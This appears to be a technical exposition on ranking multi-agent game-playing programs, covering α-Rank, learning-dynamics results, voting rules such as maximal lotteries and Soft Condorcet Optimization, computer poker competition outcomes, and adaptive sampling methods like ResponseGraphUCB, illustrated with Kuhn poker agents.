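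| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

The snapshot at 86.4% ranked above several that had trained for longer. The researchers also computed the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium at each stage of training. Both methods gave weight mainly to recent snapshots, but they sometimes ranked them in different orders. An older snapshot could also return after dropping out under both methods.

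The soccer agents played two against two in a physics simulator. Six of the ten agents had positive scores, led by C (0.42), A (0.17) and B (0.16). An earlier study of the same agents also found these three to be the strongest. The payoff table contained many cycles, so it is a better test of the method than the Go table, where one agent beats all the others.

The agents for three- and four-player Kuhn poker came from fictitious play, in which each new agent is an approximate best response to the average of its predecessors. Each seat had four agents, numbered 0 to 3, with agent 0 playing at random, which gives 64 line-ups for three players and 256 for four. With three players, the line-up 2–3–3 scored 0.22, ahead of 3–3–3 with 0.14 and 3–2–3 with 0.12. With four players, the best line-up scored only 0.08, and the line-up of the latest agents, 3–3–3–3, came fifth with 0.06. Because each score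 is for a whole line-up, a developer choosing an agent for the first seat must add up the scores of every line-up with that agent in that seat.

In Leduc poker, a larger toy game with six cards and two betting rounds, each of the two seats had three agents from successive stages of a training method called PSRO. The line-up 0–0, with agent 0 in each seat, got the whole score, which means that neither player gains by switching to one of the other agents. This is surprising if the agents are numbered in training order, because PSRO trains each new agent to do well against the earlier ones. Omidshafiei and colleagues note only that the result agrees with a previous analysis of the same data.

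The rankings look plausible in most of these games, but none of the tests included an independent measure of the correct order. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that α-Rank produces a usable summary of a large table than that the summary is correct.

### What it offers over an equilibrium

α-Rank's practical advantage is greatest outside two-player zero-sum games. Nash equilibria there are hard to compute and can disagree, whereas α-Rank always produces one ranking for a given α and *m*. The computation takes time at most cubic in the number of line-ups. The transition matrix is also mostly empty, because only one player changes at a time. With six players and four agents each there are 4,096 line-ups, but each leads directly to only 18 others, so 99.5% of the entries are zero.

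According to Omidshafiei and colleagues, an equilibrium prescribes what a rational player should do against rational opponents, whereas α-Rank describes which agents survive when players keep copying the more successful ones. The population abandons an agent whose score is near zero. The scores are not meant as probabilities for choosing which agent to play. A player who chose each of the three Kuhn agents with probability 1/3 would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand to Bluffer.

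### Line-ups, margins and clones

Polynomial time in the number of line-ups can still be impractical, because ten players with ten agents each have ten billion line-ups. In *α<sup>α</sup>-Rank* (2019), Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the original method infeasible beyond a small number of players. Their version samples the chain instead of building all of it, and starts with a few agents per player, adding others when they are useful. They used it on a problem with about 33 million line-ups. They acknowledge that its worst-case running time is similar, so the improvement depends on most line-ups being irrelevant.

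The infinite-α limit also ignores how much an agent wins by. Caller's edge over Bluffer is 1/12 of a chip, but it counts as much as an edge of a hundred chips. If a short match wrongly shows Bluffer ahead of Caller, no arrow leaves Bluffer, and its score rises from 1/3 to 1. The ranking can therefore depend on one close result, which is why Rowland and colleagues study how many games it takes to get the arrows right.

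When a game has several sinks, however, margins strongly affect the scores at large finite α. Suppose two otherwise similar sinks each consist of one line-up, and that leaving lowers a player's payoff by at least 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. With *m* = 50 and α = 1, a losing mutant takes over about 70 times as often in the first sink as in the second, and at α = 2 about 10,000 times as often. The populations then spend nearly all their time in the second sink, and the first gets a score close to zero although it is also an equilibrium. An evaluator can avoid this by setting α to infinity and giving every losing change the same tiny probability, but then the margins have no influence.

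Copying an agent also changes the ranking. With a second Caller in the pool and infinite α, the population spends 40% of its time at Tight and 20% at each of Bluffer and the two Callers. A population of Bluffers now has two kinds of mutant that can replace it, so it lasts half as long. Tight moves from a tie to first place because the agent it does best against has been copied, as happened under Elo. Nash averaging and deviation ratings leave the three ratings tied in this case.

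### Do learners end up in the sinks?

α-Rank claims to describe how populations behave, so it matters how well its sinks match the behaviour of learning rules. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink. An attractor is a smallest possible region that draws in every path starting close enough to it. The theorem therefore implies that there are finitely many attractors, which researchers had not known.

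A much stronger result holds for two-player zero-sum games, the main case in poker. Biggar and Shames (2025) explain in *Preference Graphs* that the response graph of such a game has exactly one sink. In *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023), they show that this sink determines the dynamic's only attractor, which consists of all mixtures that use no line-up outside the sink, regardless of the sizes of the payoffs. An evaluator can therefore identify the agents that are certain to disappear just by following the graph's arrows.

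For Tight, Bluffer and Caller the sink is the whole graph, so the theorem rules nothing out. Nor does it say how much time a population spends with each agent, and on this question the replicator dynamics and α-Rank disagree. In a single population, the shares of the three agents circle around the Nash equilibrium forever. The average payoff in a zero-sum population is zero, so the replicator equation reduces to

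$$\frac{d}{dt}\log x_i = (Ax)_i.$$

Over one full cycle, $\log x_i$ returns to its starting value, so the average of $(Ax)_i$ is zero. The average shares therefore satisfy the same equations as the equilibrium and equal its weights, whereas α-Rank with infinite α gives each agent one third. α-Rank's scores describe a population in which mutations are rare and one agent at a time takes over completely. Other models of learning can produce different scores.

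When payoffs don't sum to zero, even the location of the attractors can differ from that of the sinks. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproved the hypothesis that each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor.

Biggar and Papadimitriou's counterexamples rely on a weakness of the graph: each arrow changes only one player's choice. Suppose either of two players would gain by changing alone, but if both change they reach a line-up outside the sink. The graph has no arrow from the sink to that line-up. Under the replicator dynamics, though, both populations shift gradually and at the same time, so the path can lead to a mixture that includes it. By combining several small games with this property, Biggar and Papadimitriou built a two-player game with two sinks but only one attractor. They also give a condition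 on 2×2 parts of a two-player game that guarantees that sinks and attractors match, and zero-sum games satisfy it.

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, studied a broader family of learning rules, in which players favour whatever has earned the most in total so far, with a penalty that keeps them from concentrating on it too quickly. They prove that no profitable change can lead out of the line-ups in a stable region. The reverse is not true in general, but it holds if those line-ups form a complete smaller game, with each player restricted to certain agents. They construct a three-player game, with two choices per player, in which no profitable change leaves a certain set of line-ups, yet learners who start arbitrarily close to that set drift away from it. To address this, they propose a test that uses the sizes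 of the payoffs, which α-Rank ignores at infinite α.

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) proves that a sink is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics if it is a simple cycle, meaning that each line-up in it has only one arrow leading out. It is not yet known which of the more complicated sinks are also attractors.

For games with several sinks, *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) computes the chance that players end up in each sink from a given starting point, instead of letting rare mistakes carry them from one sink to another. The players follow a random walk that chooses each profitable change with a probability proportional to the gain, and changes that make no difference to the payoff with a vanishingly small probability. Because the result depends on the starting point, the method suits an evaluator who knows, for example, which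 agents are already in use.

Finding the sinks takes little more time than reading the payoff table. But Hakim and colleagues note that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the game is given by its rules, as poker is, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. The method is therefore practical for a pool of agents but not for poker itself.

The Kuhn meta-game has only one sink, so the walk always ends up there. If it continues inside the sink, the gains still slightly affect how much time it spends at each agent. It spends 36% of its time at Bluffer and 32% each at Tight and Caller.

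### Games with many moves, and many games at once

α-Rank works from a payoff table, so the underlying game can have any number of moves and random events. In *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, Koliou and Vouros applied it to a cooperative game in which two players colour the ten blocks of a grid, and the colours of some blocks are hidden at first. The players earn points when neighbouring blocks have different colours and lose points when the colours match or when both players try to colour the same block.

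Eleven agents were trained separately, each with a bonus for following a particular style, such as a preference for warm colours or small blocks. Each pair of agents then played 5,000 games, with the style bonus excluded from the payoffs. At α = 2, with populations of 100, the top line-up scored 0.42. It paired an agent that preferred warm colours and small blocks with one that preferred cool colours and large blocks. This pairing makes sense because the two rarely get in each other's way. As α increased to 10, its score rose to 1.

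The only two line-ups that Koliou and Vouros identified as Nash equilibria were missing from the top six. They attribute this to the poor average payoff of one agent in those line-ups, and present it as a difference between the two methods. But they also report that no arrow leaves the top line-up, which would make it a Nash equilibrium by definition and contradict their finding of only two. The seats are interchangeable, so the top line-up should also have the same score as its mirror image, which is not in the top six. The agents' average payoffs ranged only from 3.13 to 3.18, so noise in the simulations may have reversed some of the arrows.

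Researchers still use α-Rank, both inside training and for comparing finished programs. Li, Schultz and colleagues used it in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) to test search algorithms written by a language model. They compared each new algorithm with 15 established ones in more than 400 games, including poker games, and gave every algorithm the same knowledge of the game and 50 milliseconds per move. They chose α-Rank because some of the games had more than two players or payoffs that didn't sum to zero, and because cycles would distort Elo ratings.

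Over five runs, the new algorithms ranked above PUCT, the search rule behind AlphaZero, in 65% of the 50 games used to develop them. The figure was 62% for 19 other established games and 70% for 360 newly generated ones. It was 53%, about even, for 17 games where all the algorithms relied on the same trained neural networks. Scores from different games are not on a common scale, so instead of averaging them, Li and colleagues treated the ranking of the algorithms in each game as one voter's ballot.

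## Ranking by votes and elimination

Li and colleagues treated each game as a voter, an approach called Voting-as-Evaluation that Lanctot and colleagues had proposed in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. A ballot can come from a task, which orders agents by score, or from a game, which orders its players by result. The paper's example is a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. An evaluator who averages the scores has to invent an exchange rate between, for example, seconds of cycling and baskets, and that rate can decide who wins. Voting needs only the finishing order in each event.

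### Condorcet winners

Suppose agents A, B and C compete in the five events. C wins two, with A second both times. A also wins two, with B second in one and C second in the other. B wins the remaining event, with C second.

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. This makes C a Condorcet winner, an agent that beats every other agent in these pairwise counts. A weak Condorcet winner may also tie some of them. Elo nevertheless gives A and C the same rating, because A beats B four times, so A and C each win six of their ten pairwise comparisons.

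Several voting rules always put a Condorcet winner first. Ranked pairs sorts the pairwise results from the widest margin to the narrowest and accepts them in turn, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts A over B by three votes, then C over A and C over B by one vote each, which gives the order C, A, B. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the order that agrees with the most pairwise judgements on the ballots. It also picks C, A, B, which agrees with ten of the fifteen judgements, more than any other order.

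### The Kuhn cycle as an election

Suppose each match between two Kuhn agents is a ballot, and the matches are so long that the better agent in each pair always wins. Bluffer beats Tight, Tight beats Caller and Caller beats Bluffer, so there is no Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs must drop one of the three results, but the margins are equal, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which.

A maximal lottery avoids this by returning probabilities instead of a winner. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of ballots that place *x* above *y*, minus the number that place *y* above *x*. A lottery *p* is maximal if, for every agent *y*,

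$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} \ge 0.$$

If we draw an agent from the lottery, no rival beats the drawn agent on average. The lottery is a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game with *M* as its payoff table. For long matches between the Kuhn agents, it gives each agent a probability of 1/3, while the equilibrium computed from chips gave 1/6 to Tight, 1/3 to Bluffer and 1/2 to Caller.

Match length determines how closely the ballots reflect differences in chips won. In matches of 100 hands, Bluffer beats Tight about 99% of the time, Tight beats Caller 92% and Caller beats Bluffer 71%. The maximal lottery then gives 19% to Tight, 37% to Bluffer and 44% to Caller. This is close to the chip equilibrium because a larger edge in chips wins more of these short matches. If each hand is a ballot, Bluffer beats Tight by eight hands to four and the other pairs are even. Bluffer and Caller are then both weak Condorcet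 winners, and any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery that gives Tight zero probability.

Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that ballots ignore the size of wins, so one win of ten chips counts for less than seven wins of one chip. In poker this can rule out a good agent. When Gambler, which bluffs with a J and calls with a Q, is added to the other three agents in long matches, it beats Tight and Bluffer and loses to Caller. The lottery gives Tight, Caller and Gambler a probability of 1/3 each and Bluffer nothing, because Bluffer has the same wins and losses as Gambler against Tight and Caller and also loses to Gambler. Yet Bluffer wins three times as many chips from Tight as Gambler does and loses only a third as many to Caller, and the chip equilibrium gives it a probability of 1/6.

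Lanctot and colleagues turn the lottery into a full ranking by repeatedly removing agents and sorting them into levels, much as Czarnecki and colleagues formed their clusters. In this pool, Tight, Caller and Gambler share the top level, and Bluffer is alone below them.

### What the voting rules guarantee

Researchers who study voting compare rules by the properties they guarantee. Lanctot and colleagues consider three especially relevant to evaluation:

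- **Condorcet consistency:** a Condorcet winner comes first whenever there is one.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate sets of tasks both put an agent first, the combined set does too.
- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of an agent does not change which of the other agents win.

No deterministic rule can satisfy both Condorcet and population consistency. Ranked pairs satisfies only Condorcet consistency, and rules that award points for each place on a ballot satisfy only population consistency. Maximal lotteries can satisfy both, along with clone consistency, because they output a probability distribution. For example, if a second Caller joins the Kuhn cycle, the two Callers share a probability of one third, and Tight and Bluffer keep one third each.

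Copying a task changes the result because each copy adds a ballot. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted ratings that ignore redundant tasks, but Lanctot and colleagues reject that aim because it leaves the evaluator no way to give important tasks more weight. Under their approach, the evaluator has to notice when a benchmark repeats a task under different names.

The researchers compared nine voting rules with Nash averaging on the scores of eight learning programs in 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking, but all nine rules put the program Rainbow first. Nash averaging on the raw scores would have put all its weight on a skiing game, where the scores are below −10,000. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, it gave a four-way tie for first and used only four games.

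They then added human players and a program that plays at random. The voting rules kept the original eight programs in almost the same order, while Nash averaging now relied on four games, only one of which it had used before. The voting rules disagreed about the humans. Plurality, which counts only first places, ranked them top because they had the best score in 19 games, although six of the eight programs beat them in most games.

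Results were similar for 25 language models on the eight AgentBench tasks. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner, but Nash averaging tied it with GPT-3.5-turbo by putting 86.5% of the weight on a shopping task, the only one where GPT-4 did not come first. An adversarial choice of tasks can help find weaknesses, but here it left the other seven tasks with little influence on the ranking.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

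Most voting rules assume that every ballot ranks every agent, while in practice many pairs have never met. The Kemeny–Young rule can use partial ballots, but the number of possible lists explodes. For the sixteen algorithms in Li and colleagues' study there are about 21 trillion. They therefore used a method from Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, which gives each agent *a* a rating $\theta_a$ and minimises

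$$L(\theta)=\sum_{a,b} N(a,b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{(\theta_a-\theta_b)/\tau}},$$

where $N(a,b)$ is the number of ballots that place *a* above *b*. The fraction is close to 0 if the ratings agree with such a ballot and close to 1 if they contradict it. The sum is therefore a smooth version of the number of judgements that the ranking gets wrong, and a smaller τ makes it sharper. Elo's loss has no such ceiling, so a result that strongly contradicts the ratings counts for far more than one mistake.

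The difference can change who comes first. Suppose two ballots rank A, B, C and three rank C, A, B. C beats each rival by three votes to two, but A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, so Elo puts A first. Soft Condorcet Optimization puts C first, and Lanctot and colleagues prove that this holds in general: wherever the loss is lowest, a Condorcet winner has the highest rating allowed. For a Condorcet winner *c* and a rival *b*, the two terms of the loss add up to

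$$N(b,c) + \frac{N(c,b)-N(b,c)}{1+e^{(\theta_c-\theta_b)/\tau}}.$$

The numerator is positive, so raising *c*'s rating always lowers the loss. The ratings need an upper limit, because otherwise they could spread apart forever.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that an algorithm finds the lowest point. The loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck. A convex variant that uses a Fenchel–Young loss always converges, but it puts A first in the five-ballot example, as Elo does.

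Lanctot and colleagues tested gradient descent on 12,680 sets of ballots from PrefLib, an archive of elections and other rankings. For up to ten candidates, they could compute the exact Kemeny–Young list, and the method disagreed with it on an average of at most 4.3% of pairs in every size group. When there was a Condorcet winner, the method put it first at least 92% of the time in each group with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time with more. In simulated tournaments of four-player games, it came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Elo did about as well when opponents were drawn at random, and worse when they were matched by skill.

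The researchers' largest test of Soft Condorcet Optimization used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. A payoff table covering every line-up would need about 10<sup>32</sup> entries, but each game can be treated as one ballot that ranks its seven players. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games, then counted how many of the 21 pairs of players in each remaining game a ranking put in the wrong order. Random guessing would average 10.5 errors per game, while Elo averaged 8.34, Soft Condorcet Optimization 8.10 and its convex variant 8.05. These are the lowest errors reached during training. Errors rose again with more training, so achieving these results in practice would require knowing when to stop. The earlier voting paper had found Copeland's rule, which counts opponents beaten, significantly better than Elo on these data, but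 in this slightly modified test the two were level.

On the Kuhn cycle in long matches, three rankings have equally low loss: Bluffer, Tight, Caller; Tight, Caller, Bluffer; and Caller, Bluffer, Tight. Each contradicts one result. The method settles on one of them by chance, or leaves the ratings equal if they start equal and it uses all the data at every step. The lottery's three-way tie represents a cycle more accurately.

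### Two rankings for the same poker programs

Organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, also had to decide what counts as winning. In 2007, the artificial-intelligence association AAAI announced that the organisers would judge programs on robustness (the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head), on the ability to exploit weaker opponents for more money, or on both. *Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) describes the two rules that followed. The total bankroll rule ranks programs by average winnings against the whole field. The instant runoff rule repeatedly removes the program that has done worst against those still in. In its usual form, the program with the lowest bankroll goes out in each round (Spice, 2016, *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*).

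The two lists differed sharply in the no-limit contest of 2008, where programs could bet any amount they had. Each pair played 100,000 hands, and *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) gives these average winnings in small bets per hand:

| Program | All four programs | Without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | **1.378** | −0.618 | |
| BluffBot | 1.023 | 0.251 | −0.109 |
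| Hyperborean08 | 0.954 | **0.367** | **0.109** |
| Ballarat | −3.355 | | |

Tartanian2 led on total winnings because it took 5.371 bets per hand from Ballarat, more than twice what Hyperborean08 took. It lost to both of the other agents in the top three, so it came last once Ballarat was eliminated. The runoff reversed the top three's order by total winnings.

Hyperborean08 was the Condorcet winner in chips, meaning it won chips on average against every other program. Such a program always wins the runoff. Its average is positive in every round, and the averages of all remaining programs, including the winner, add up to zero, so another program must have a negative average and is eliminated first. Unlike a ballot, the runoff accounts for the size of wins, but only against programs that are still in it.

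A cycle removes that protection. Tight and Caller tie for last in the three-agent Kuhn pool, and the winner depends on which is eliminated first. Caller wins if Tight goes out, because it beats Bluffer, and Bluffer wins if Caller goes out, because it beats Tight. Adding a clone of Bluffer breaks the tie by putting Tight clearly last, and Caller then beats both Bluffers.

Cycles occur among real poker programs. Littman and Zinkevich, in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, report that BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.527 small bets per hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1.168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.190. Each pair played 40,000 hands, and even Teddy's win, the narrowest, was more than six times its standard deviation, so luck is very unlikely to explain the cycle. Hyperborean beat all three, so the cycle mattered for second place but not for first.

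By 2010 some teams had adapted to the rules by entering separate programs for the total bankroll and runoff rankings (University of Alberta, 2010). In 2012 Hyperborean lost no one-on-one no-limit match and won the runoff, while Little.Rock won on total bankroll by taking chips from weak entries, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*. In 2017 PokerBot5 came fifth in the runoff but second on total bankroll, where it was too close to the leader to separate the two reliably (Waugh, 2017, *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*).

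The runoff can depend on a few close matches between the last remaining programs. In 2016 the organisers ran extra matches to separate the top four no-limit programs, but accidentally used the same sequence of cards in all of them. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, wrote that this left an effective sample size of two between the top programs. Baby Tartanian8, originally third in the runoff, came first after the organisers ran new matches.

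### Equilibria that need only rankings

*Nash without Numbers* extends voting from ranking agents to choosing a best response. Each player ranks its own options for every combination of choices the other players might make, without specifying how much it prefers one to another. If the opponents randomise, the player treats its ranking for each combination as a ballot, weighted by the probability of that combination. A voting rule then picks the best response. In an equilibrium, every player uses only options that win its own vote.

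Suppose two players choose among the three Kuhn agents. Against Tight, a player ranks Bluffer first, then Tight, then Caller. Against Bluffer, the order is Caller, Bluffer, Tight. Against Caller, it is Tight, Caller, Bluffer. The Borda rule gives two points for first place and one for second. If the opponent plays each agent a third of the time, every agent averages one point, so it is an equilibrium for both players to mix evenly. Mixing evenly is not an equilibrium when payoffs are counted in chips, because Bluffer beats the even mixture.

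*Nash without Numbers* proves that such an equilibrium exists for several families of voting rules, including Borda and maximal lotteries. If voters give scores equal to their payoffs, the definition reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. But under Borda, a game of pure conflict may no longer be zero-sum, so the fast methods for zero-sum games may not apply.

On the same Atari scores, an equilibrium between a player choosing programs and a player choosing games favoured Rainbow even when the games were chosen adversarially. The four-way tie under Nash averaging therefore came partly from rescaling the scores. A second application used 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader. Members rated their own willingness to lead and ranked the others, and the two most willing went to a runoff. In about 70% of the elections, given the members' stated preferences, at least one of them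 could have got a better outcome by submitting a different rating or ranking.

The paper also bounds how much is lost by discarding payoffs. Suppose a player's payoffs are never negative and add up to one across its options, whatever the opponents do. Good voting rules then pick a response whose worst-case shortfall from the true best response is between a quarter and a half. For two players who learn by fictitious play, discarding payoffs raises the guaranteed limit on what a player can gain by deviating, from 1/2 to 3/4. These are worst-case bounds, and 3/4 is very loose when no payoff can exceed one.

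## Ranking from too few and noisy games

One unlucky match between Caller and Bluffer can change the α-Rank scores of all three Kuhn agents, because the evaluator estimates the payoff table from a sample of hands. Rowland and colleagues worked out how many games a reliable ranking requires and which games to play first, and later researchers have tried to reduce that number.

### How many games are enough

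At infinite α, a ranking depends only on the directions of the arrows in the response graph. Let Δ be the smallest difference that any change of agent makes to the payoff of the player making it. If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of its true value, every arrow points the right way. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded results is likely to stray, and Rowland and colleagues use it to prove a guarantee. With *K* players, |*S*| line-ups and payoffs between −*M* and *M*, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of games for every line-up exceeds

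$$\frac{8M^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S|K}{\delta}.$$

For the Kuhn agents, Δ is 1/12 of a chip, *M* is 2 and there are nine line-ups. At 95% confidence the formula gives about 30,300 hands per line-up, or 273,000 in all.

This is far more than the three agents need. Three of the nine line-ups pit an agent against its own copy, where the average is zero by symmetry, and the other six are three pairings counted twice. An evaluator therefore has to estimate only three averages, each to within 1/12 of a chip, which takes about 5,500 hands per pairing by Hoeffding's inequality. That figure covers hands as noisy as a coin flip between winning and losing two chips. With the actual spread of results and a normal approximation, 900 hands per pairing are enough to identify all three winners about 95% of the time, but an evaluator would have to know the gaps between the agents beforehand to plan on 900.

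Rowland and colleagues also give a bound for finite α, where payoff sizes matter, on the number of games needed to estimate every line-up's share of time to within an error ε. The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With α = 1, populations of 50 and shares accurate to five percentage points, it requires more than 10<sup>200</sup> hands per line-up in the Kuhn meta-game. It is this large because the proof relies on a good relative estimate of every transition probability, including the chance that an agent losing four chips a hand takes over a whole population. In the researchers' simulations, about a thousand games per line-up gave reasonably accurate rankings for soccer and poker agents, and fewer games were enough for smaller values of α.

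Elo has a weaker guarantee. For three agents, about 2,300 games per pair are enough, with 95% confidence, to bring each agent's total predicted wins against the others within 0.1 of what unlimited data would give. The number of games needed doesn't depend on the gap between agents, because the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the totals, not the agents' order.

### Choosing the next game

Since nobody knows the gaps in advance, Rowland and colleagues turn the problem into many small ones. Each arrow in the response graph poses a question about two line-ups that differ in one player's agent: which of them pays that player more? Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The Kuhn meta-game has 18 such questions. Their algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, works through them together:

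1. List every pair of line-ups that an arrow connects.
2. Choose a line-up from an unresolved pair, play one game and update its average and confidence interval.
3. Remove a pair from the list when its two intervals no longer overlap.
4. When the list is empty, compute the ranking from the estimated table.

The researchers tried four ways of choosing the line-up in step 2. The first draws at random from the line-ups with unresolved pairs. The second, uniform-exhaustive, picks a random pair and plays both its line-ups until the pair is resolved. The third favours line-ups that appear in many unresolved pairs, because one game with such a line-up helps resolve several of them. The fourth favours the line-up with the fewest games so far.

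The intervals come from either Hoeffding's inequality or the Clopper–Pearson method, which is tighter but works only for win-or-lose results. They must be wider than ordinary 95% intervals because the algorithm checks them after every game, and each check is another chance for error. Rowland and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error δ among all the questions and checks. They prove that the resulting graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, however the algorithm chooses its games.

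That protection requires many more hands. With their Hoeffding intervals, determining whether Caller or Bluffer does better against Bluffer would take about 215,000 hands in each of the two line-ups, seven times the number from the fixed bound. The widest gap, between Bluffer and Caller against Tight, would take about 6,700. Adaptive play saves hands by stopping early on easy comparisons, but a pool with one very close pair still needs many hands for that pair.

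Symmetry also reduces the number of games needed. On a small two-player game, ResponseGraphUCB needed 244 games when it treated every line-up as unknown, but 20 when it used the fact that swapping the players only swaps the results.

### From uncertain payoffs to uncertain rankings

An evaluator who runs out of time before the list is empty can still report a range for each agent's score. The intervals fix the direction of some arrows and leave others open. Trying every combination of directions for the open arrows would give the range, but the number of combinations doubles with each open arrow.

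Rowland and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the share of time a random walk spends at a node is one divided by the average number of steps it takes to return there. An agent's highest possible score therefore corresponds to the shortest possible average return time, and its lowest to the longest. Finding these scores is a stochastic shortest-path problem, in which a planner at each node chooses the directions of the open arrows that touch it.

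The planner might use an arrow in one direction at one end and in the opposite direction at the other. Problems with a consistency rule that forbids this are hard in general. The researchers prove that the rule can be dropped here, because some consistent plan always does as well as the best inconsistent one. Without the rule, standard methods such as linear programming solve the problem quickly.

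After 300 hands per pairing, a typical 95% interval for the Kuhn agents settles that Bluffer beats Tight and that Tight beats Caller, but not who wins between Caller and Bluffer. If Caller wins, the walk goes round the cycle and returns to Bluffer after three steps on average, so Bluffer's score is 1/3. If Bluffer wins, no arrow leaves it and its score is 1. The ranges at infinite α are:

| Results still in doubt | Tight | Bluffer | Caller |
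|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Caller v. Bluffer | 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Caller v. Bluffer and Tight v. Caller | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If one of three results is in doubt, both a three-way tie and an outright winner are possible. In larger pools, the ranges can also be wider than necessary, because the method treats each open arrow separately even when no single payoff table would allow that combination of arrows.

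### Soccer and poker agents

Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on three kinds of meta-game. The first kind was random two-player games in which no win rate was too close to 50%. The algorithm needed fewer games with Clopper–Pearson intervals than with Hoeffding intervals. A relaxed version accepts an answer once the two intervals overlap by less than a chosen amount. This version loses the guarantee, but it needed roughly a tenth as many games as the others and still made few mistakes.

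The soccer test had ten agents, which makes 100 line-ups and 900 pairs to compare. The researchers capped the budget at 100,000 games, and the versions without relaxation used all of it. Demanding more confidence could make the result worse, because the uniform-exhaustive rule then used most of its games on a handful of close pairs and never got to many of the others. More arrows ended up wrong than when the rule accepted a higher risk of error on each one. This is a good reason for an evaluator with a fixed budget not to insist on 99% confidence.

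The third test used three-player Kuhn poker with three agents in each seat, which gives 27 line-ups and 81 questions. Rankings improved with more games, as in soccer, but varied much more between repetitions. Rowland and colleagues conjecture that close payoffs cause this variation. Many more of the payoff gaps in the poker table are near zero, where small errors reverse arrows.

Ranking poker agents is probably harder than this test suggests. The researchers drew a winner at random with the probabilities in the payoff table instead of dealing cards, so the results had none of the one- or two-chip swings that make Caller's edge over Bluffer hard to see.

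### Near-ties

Halving the gap between two agents quadruples the number of games needed to tell which is better, and no number of games is enough if they are equal. Rowland and colleagues exclude exact ties from their guarantee because no adaptive method can be sure of stopping on them. Suppose a method promises to name the better of two agents with 95% confidence, however small the gap. Any short record of games between equal agents is almost as likely when either agent has a tiny edge. So if the method often stopped and named a winner between equal agents, it would also name the wrong one too often when one or the other was slightly better. With equal agents, it can therefore stop at most about 10% of the time.

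Kuhn poker scored by hands won contains two such ties. ResponseGraphUCB with full confidence would usually play those pairs forever.

An evaluator could decide in advance to count edges below some size as ties, but α-Rank's scores then depend on how it treats ties. If Caller's edge over Bluffer counts as a tie and the populations have 50 members, the original rule gives a tied mutant a 1/50 chance of taking over, and Bluffer's score is 96%. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) gives tied agents an even chance of replacing each other, which lowers Bluffer's score to 60%. If the edge instead counts as a win for Caller, Bluffer's score is 33%.

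Methods that use the size of payoffs are less affected by noise. With Nash averaging, the mixture's loss is no larger than the error in the payoff table, so the number of games needed depends on how much loss an evaluator can tolerate, not on the closest pair of agents.

### Playing only the games that matter

ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine the direction of every arrow in the response graph, including arrows that cannot affect the ranking. Rashid and colleagues show how this wastes games with an example of two good agents and two bad ones. The good agents always beat the bad ones, and the second good agent beats the first 55% of the time, so α-Rank gives the second good agent the whole score. The order of the two bad agents does not affect this result, yet ResponseGraphUCB divides its games between the bad pair and the good pair.

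Their method starts from a probability distribution over payoff tables, which implies a distribution over rankings. For each possible game, it calculates how the possible results would change the distribution and how much uncertainty about the ranking would remain. It then plays the game expected to leave the least uncertainty. This concentrated the games on the two good agents. In the four-agent game the final gain over ResponseGraphUCB was small, but with three good agents and five bad ones it was clear. The gain grew further when the researchers specified for both methods which entries of the table had to be equal.

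The bad agents in these examples are exactly even with one another, a case that ResponseGraphUCB's theory excludes, so the examples are close to a worst case for it. In a game with 16 payoffs, Rashid and colleagues run α-Rank 80,000 times to choose one match to play. That much computation is worthwhile when matches take a long time, and they mention that a full match of the video game Dota 2 can take two hours. It makes much less sense for hands of toy poker that take microseconds to simulate. An alternative based on how far each result would move the distribution needed less computation and did about as well.

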